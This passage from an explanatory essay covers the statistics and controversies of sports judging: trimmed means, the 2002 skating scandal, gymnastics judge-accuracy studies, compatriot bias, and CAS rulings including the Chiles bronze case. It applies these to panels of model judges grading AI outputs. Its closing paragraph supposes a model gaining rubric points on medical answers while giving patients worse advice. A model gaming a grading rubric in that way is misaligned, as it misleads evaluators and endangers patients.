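| 8.3, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, **9.0** | 8.50 | 8.56 | 8.5 |
| 8.3, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, **10.0** | 8.50 | 8.76 | 8.5 |
| 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, **9.0**, **9.0** | 8.70 | 8.70 | 8.6 |
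| 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, **10.0**, **10.0** | 9.03 | 9.10 | 8.6 |

One biased judge can raise the trimmed mean by at most 0.1, however high a mark they give. That limit doesn't hold for two biased judges, because trimming removes only one of their marks. If both give 9.0, the trimmed mean is no better than a plain mean.

The median of five marks would protect the score from two biased judges, though not from three. But it uses less of the information in honest marks, so if their errors follow a bell curve, it is typically about 12% further from the right score than the trimmed mean is.

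Trimming also does little to reduce the effect of a small bias. Suppose one of five judges adds a few hundredths of a point, too little to change the order of the marks, and her mark is equally likely to be in any position. Her mark counts three times out of five and then makes up a third of the average, so its average weight is a fifth, the same as in a plain mean.

### The 2002 skating scandal

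Figure skating used to be much more vulnerable to a single judge. Each judge gave marks of up to 6.0, but these were used only to rank the skaters, and the skaters ranked first by most judges won. In the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges put Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia first, and four chose Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada. The French judge then said that the head of her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians, but she later withdrew the statement. The International Skating Union suspended both the judge and the federation head, and the Canadians received a second set of gold medals.

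In a five-to-four vote, any one judge on the winning side can reverse the result, even if she barely prefers one pair of skaters to the other. Under the points system that the International Skating Union adopted in 2004, a judge who slightly prefers one pair can add only slightly to its score. But a small bias can now add a little to the score for every element, even if it would not have changed the judge's ranking, which was all that counted before.

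At first the union also hid which judge gave which mark, so that no one could check whether a judge had kept a bargain. This secrecy made it harder for outsiders to detect bias, and the union ended it in 2016.

### Measuring the judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) studied how accurate gymnastics judges are, using about 118,000 marks for some 18,000 performances at 21 international competitions between 2013 and 2016. They used the median of the panel's marks as the reference for each performance, adding marks from reference judges and later video reviews where these existed.

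Judges were much closer to the reference on good routines than on poor ones, probably because a nearly perfect routine has fewer faults to miss or dispute. Whether an error is unusually large therefore depends on the quality of the routine. For example, if judges' marks typically vary by 0.4 points for a routine that deserves 6.0 and by 0.1 for one that deserves 9.5, an error of 0.3 is ordinary for the first but three times the usual size for the second.

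Mercier and Heiniger build this into a marking score. For each performance, they divide the judge's error by the typical error on that apparatus for a routine of that quality:

m = (mark − reference) / σ(reference)

A judge's overall marking score is the square root of the average of m². A perfect judge scores 0 and an ordinary one about 1. Using a separate σ for each apparatus matters because some apparatus are harder to judge than others. When a single σ curve was used for all of them, pommel horse judges looked worse than vault judges, although the FIG thought it highly unlikely that the pommel horse judges were less competent.

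The marking score also helps to find suspicious marks. The researchers flag a mark if its error is more than twice what is usual for that judge on such a routine. If the typical error is 0.2 points, a precise judge with a marking score of 0.5 is flagged for errors above 0.2 points, and an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 for errors above 0.6. This rule flagged about 5% of marks. A flag doesn't prove that the judge cheated, since she may have made an honest mistake or the other judges may all have been wrong. When a panel disagrees widely, the FIG reviews the video afterwards.

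The FIG used to assess whether judges ranked the gymnasts in the right order, but stopped after Mercier and Heiniger showed that this penalized good judges who made a small error at an unlucky moment. It also insists that a judge who ranks everyone correctly but is always too generous isn't applying the Code, a fault that a correlation wouldn't detect.

The FIG drew five ordinary execution judges by lot and appointed two reference judges directly. If the reference judges agreed with each other but differed enough from the panel, the final score was halfway between the panel's average and theirs. In artistic gymnastics, the reference judges' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary judges, and in the other disciplines it was the same or worse. Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping the two extra judges but giving them no more power over the score than the others.

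These results all depend on the panel's median, so a judge who notices a fault that her colleagues miss gets a worse marking score, and a mistake the whole panel shares doesn't appear in the results. The median was still a reasonable choice because the FIG doesn't carefully review every performance, and reviewers who know the original marks may be influenced by them.

### Fast vaults and close scores

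Bučar Pajek and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure the reliability of judging in the women's events at the 2011 European Championships in Berlin. For a single judge, it was mostly above 0.8 but fell to 0.57 for the vault in the all-around final. For the average of six judges on that vault, it was 0.89.

Vaults are hard to judge because they take less than five seconds and judges have to look for as many as 22 faults. The single-judge intraclass correlation for the vault final was also low because the gymnasts were so nearly equal, which lowers any intraclass correlation. Their vault scores had a standard deviation of only 0.20 points, compared with 0.80 on the balance beam, where the single-judge figure was 0.93. The judging was also worse in the final than in qualifying, with the least accurate vault judge off by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 0.13 in qualifying.

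### Favouring compatriots

*Bias of Judging in Men's Artistic Gymnastics at the European Championship 2011* (2012) compares each execution judge's marks in Berlin with the panel's final E score, both for all gymnasts and for those of the judge's own nationality. In both comparisons, bias was mostly within 0.1 points but sometimes exceeded 0.2. Favouring a compatriot may matter most in qualifying, where it can decide who reaches a final.

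Braeunig compared figure skating with snowboarding at the Beijing Olympics, using 22,698 marks from 46 skating judges and 2,466 from eight snowboarding judges. For each mark, Braeunig tested whether the judge was more generous to a compatriot than the rest of the panel was, after adjusting for how generous that judge usually was.

Skating judges gave skaters from their own country about 0.27 points more per element and 0.11 more for each broader quality. Many of the judges did this. A bonus of 0.27 from one of nine judges adds only about 0.03 to the panel's average for an element, but these additions accumulate over the many elements in a routine.

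Snowboarding judges gave compatriots 0.36 points more on a scale of 0 to 100. To compare the sports, Braeunig divides each bias by the standard deviation of the marks, which gives 0.12 for skating and 0.01 for snowboarding. The snowboarding figure is so small partly because those marks vary widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Between two riders who both land cleanly, 0.36 points could matter more than this figure suggests, though averaging over the panel reduces its effect.

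Braeunig's explanation is that skating judges and skaters grow up in the same national clubs and learn to like the same style, while snowboarders and their judges belong to an international scene. If so, a judge may favour compatriots without intending to, and threats of punishment won't help much. But skating judges may also favour compatriots to protect their careers, because national federations nominate them, whereas the international federation appoints snowboarding judges. Skating is also more complicated to mark. Braeunig acknowledges that comparing two sports can't settle which difference matters.

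The obvious remedy is to stop judges from scoring their compatriots. Acrobatic gymnastics does this in its finals, but Braeunig considers it generally impractical because so many countries compete.

### Judges who see each other's marks

Mercier and Heiniger cite a study that found that gymnastics judges move their marks towards their colleagues' marks when they can see them. The 2009 Code therefore hid the other judges' individual marks from each judge, both before and after she gave her own. But each judge still saw the panel's final E score, so a judge whose marks were repeatedly too high could lower them on the next routine.

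This influence makes high agreement harder to interpret. In the all-around and apparatus finals, Bučar Pajek and colleagues found larger systematic differences between judges in Berlin than at the 2009 University Games in Belgrade, a lower-level competition. They suggest that the more senior judges in Berlin may have kept to their own criteria and adjusted less to the group. If this speculation is right, the panel that disagreed more was also more independent.

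Monitoring can have a similar effect. Braeunig warns that if a federation punishes judges whose marks are far from the panel's, they may become overly cautious and avoid unusual marks. A judge is then safest giving the mark she expects from her colleagues, even when she has seen something they haven't.

### Deductions for artistry

The 2009 Code required execution judges on the balance beam to deduct for poor artistry as well as technical faults. For *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*, Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues collected the forms on which five judges had recorded these deductions for 194 gymnasts in qualifying at the 2011 World Championships in Tokyo.

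The form listed specific deductions for artistry. A judge could take off 0.1 for too little variation in rhythm, 0.1 or 0.3 for a lack of sureness, 0.1 or 0.3 for weak presentation, and 0.1 for gestures that didn't suit the movements. In theory, artistry meant mastery of execution, and judges were supposed to set aside their personal taste. But the Code didn't clearly define that mastery, so judges had a list of deductions with no explanation of when to apply each one.

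The judges differed most over sureness:

| Deduction for sureness | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 21 | 87 | 57 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 78 | 94 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 158 | 76 | 9 | 30 | 92 |
| Not recorded | 0 | 19 | 4 | 47 | 14 |

Watching the same routines, Judge 1 deducted the full 0.3 from 158 gymnasts and Judge 3 from nine. Three judges never deducted anything for unsuitable gestures, while a fourth penalized nine gymnasts and the fifth penalized one. The judges' average total deductions for artistry ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 points.

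Neither Judge 1 nor Judge 3 was clearly wrong, because nobody had settled how sure a gymnast had to look. More careful judging wouldn't have removed their disagreement. The federation could have set a standard, for example by showing judges videos of routines that deserve deductions of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

The judges still agreed to some extent about whose artistry was weaker, so their deductions reflected more than private taste. The average correlation between two judges' artistry deductions was 0.60, compared with 0.73 for their other deductions. The same five people also judged everybody, so consistent harshness changed the order less than you would expect from the averages.

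Bučar Pajek and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because it comes from one competition. They expected better results from the 2013 Code, which defined artistry more clearly.

### Final scores and the "field of play"

Athletes can take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). But under the field-of-play doctrine, CAS normally refuses to review decisions that officials make during a competition. CAS has called this doctrine a "cornerstone principle", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2024 in Review* (2025). The law firm Ogier lists corruption, fraud and bad faith as exceptions.

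The doctrine protects plain mistakes as well as matters of opinion. At the 2004 Olympics in Athens, officials gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a start value, the forerunner of today's D score, of 9.9 instead of 10.0. He won bronze, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm of the United States. China Daily (2004) calculated that the missing 0.1 would have put Yang 0.051 ahead, assuming everyone would have performed the same way in the last round.

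The FIG admitted the error and suspended three judges, but it didn't change the result. Instead, it asked Hamm to give up his medal and called Yang the "true winner", as Rediff reported. CAS upheld the original result in October 2004, so Yang's score was final even though it was wrong, like a bad ruling by Hart's scorer.

### Jordan Chiles and the one-minute limit

The best-known recent case began in the women's floor final at the Paris Olympics on 5 August 2024. Ana Maria Barbosu of Romania was in third place with 13.700 when Jordan Chiles of the United States, the last to compete, scored 13.666, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026). Raising one of three averaged execution marks by a tenth of a point would have added about 0.033 to Chiles's score, almost exactly the 0.034 difference.

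Chiles's coach asked the officials to review her score, and they raised it to 13.766, which gave her the bronze medal. A coach has only one minute to make such an inquiry for the last gymnast to compete. The Romanian side appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which ruled on 10 August that the inquiry had come four seconds late. CAS restored the original score of 13.666, which put Chiles fifth, and the International Olympic Committee reassigned the medal to Barbosu.

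CAS reasoned that it could check whether an inquiry was late without replacing a judge's assessment with its own, so it didn't consider the check an exception to the field-of-play doctrine. It therefore never decided which of the two scores was right.

CAS treated another Romanian complaint differently. Sabrina Maneca-Voinea had finished fifth after losing 0.1 points for stepping outside the floor area, which she denied doing. Without the penalty, her 13.700 would have been 13.800, enough for bronze. Whether a foot crossed a line is as factual as whether a minute had passed, but CAS ruled that it couldn't review the penalty. So the doctrine separates the judging of the performance, including factual calls, right or wrong, from the procedure around it.

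Chiles's side then found a video. According to the legal website International Arbitration, it shows the coach making the inquiry 47 seconds after the score appeared and repeating it at 55 seconds. CAS refused to reopen the case. On 23 January 2026, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can review CAS awards on limited grounds, partly overturned the award and sent the case back to CAS to take the video into account. The court didn't give Chiles the medal, and it declined to examine Maneca-Voinea's penalty because it classed that as a question about the rules of the game, not law.

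The dispute is still open. Reuters' *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (November 2026) reported that the parties had asked CAS not to hold a hearing before May 2027. The medal may therefore depend on a few seconds of video examined nearly three years after the routine.

### Computers as assistants

The FIG and the technology company Fujitsu have developed a system that tracks gymnasts' joints in three dimensions and compares their movements with the Code. Judges first used it on some apparatus at the 2019 World Championships, and by the 2023 championships it covered every apparatus. It supports the judges, who still give the scores.

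Such a system works well for deductions that depend on an angle, such as how far a handstand was from vertical. A judge sitting to one side may see that angle badly, and a computer has no nationality to bias its scores. But it can't supply the definition of artistry that the Code lacks. A program trained on the Tokyo forms, where Judges 1 and 3 disagreed, would still have needed a rule for which of them to imitate.

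### What carries over to AI outputs

Dividing the scoring between panels is the easiest practice to copy. For the warfarin reply, one judge could record whether it warns of bleeding and mentions a clinician, while another, who never sees those verdicts, grades the tone. That way, a charming style can't influence the factual verdicts. But the two results shouldn't simply be added up as in gymnastics, because a kind tone doesn't make up for a missing warning.

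Model judges are also easier to keep independent than human judges, because a developer can run each one separately and store its verdict before other judges or discussion can influence it. Trimming is worth adding to protect against one wildly wrong judge, but it fails when several judges share a preference, as related models often do.

A developer can monitor judges with something like the marking score, which compares a judge's error with the usual error for that kind of answer. Without that comparison, a judge that grades difficult legal memos will look worse than one that grades simple summaries. Errors should be measured against some verdicts that experts have checked carefully, not just against the panel's median.

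Developers grading AI outputs can avoid the problem of judges scoring their compatriots more easily than sports can, because they can choose judges from companies whose models aren't under test. Leaving out a judge only when its own company's model is being graded can backfire, as Braeunig notes of similar proposals in sport. Suppose every answer deserves a 7, two judges give 7 and a third, more lenient judge gives 8.5. Most models average 7.5, but the third judge's own model averages 7.0 because only the other two grade it, so it loses half a point relative to the rest. The developer should first correct for differences in the judges' severity, or leave that judge out for all models.

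The practice of treating scores as final carries over to AI benchmarks much less well. A competition needs one result quickly, because athletes plan their next routines around the scores and medals have to be awarded. Benchmarks don't have these deadlines, so a publisher can correct a mistake like the one in Yang's start value the next day.

Rules also define what is good to a greater extent in sport than in AI grading. In gymnastics, a difficult skill is worth more than an easy one because the FIG has given it a higher value, and gymnasts change their routines when the FIG revises the Codes every four years. A gymnast who replaces a beautiful move that earns nothing with an ugly one that earns 0.2 points is competing sensibly. But a model that gains points on a medical rubric in the same way may give patients worse advice, because what keeps a patient safe doesn't depend on the rubric.
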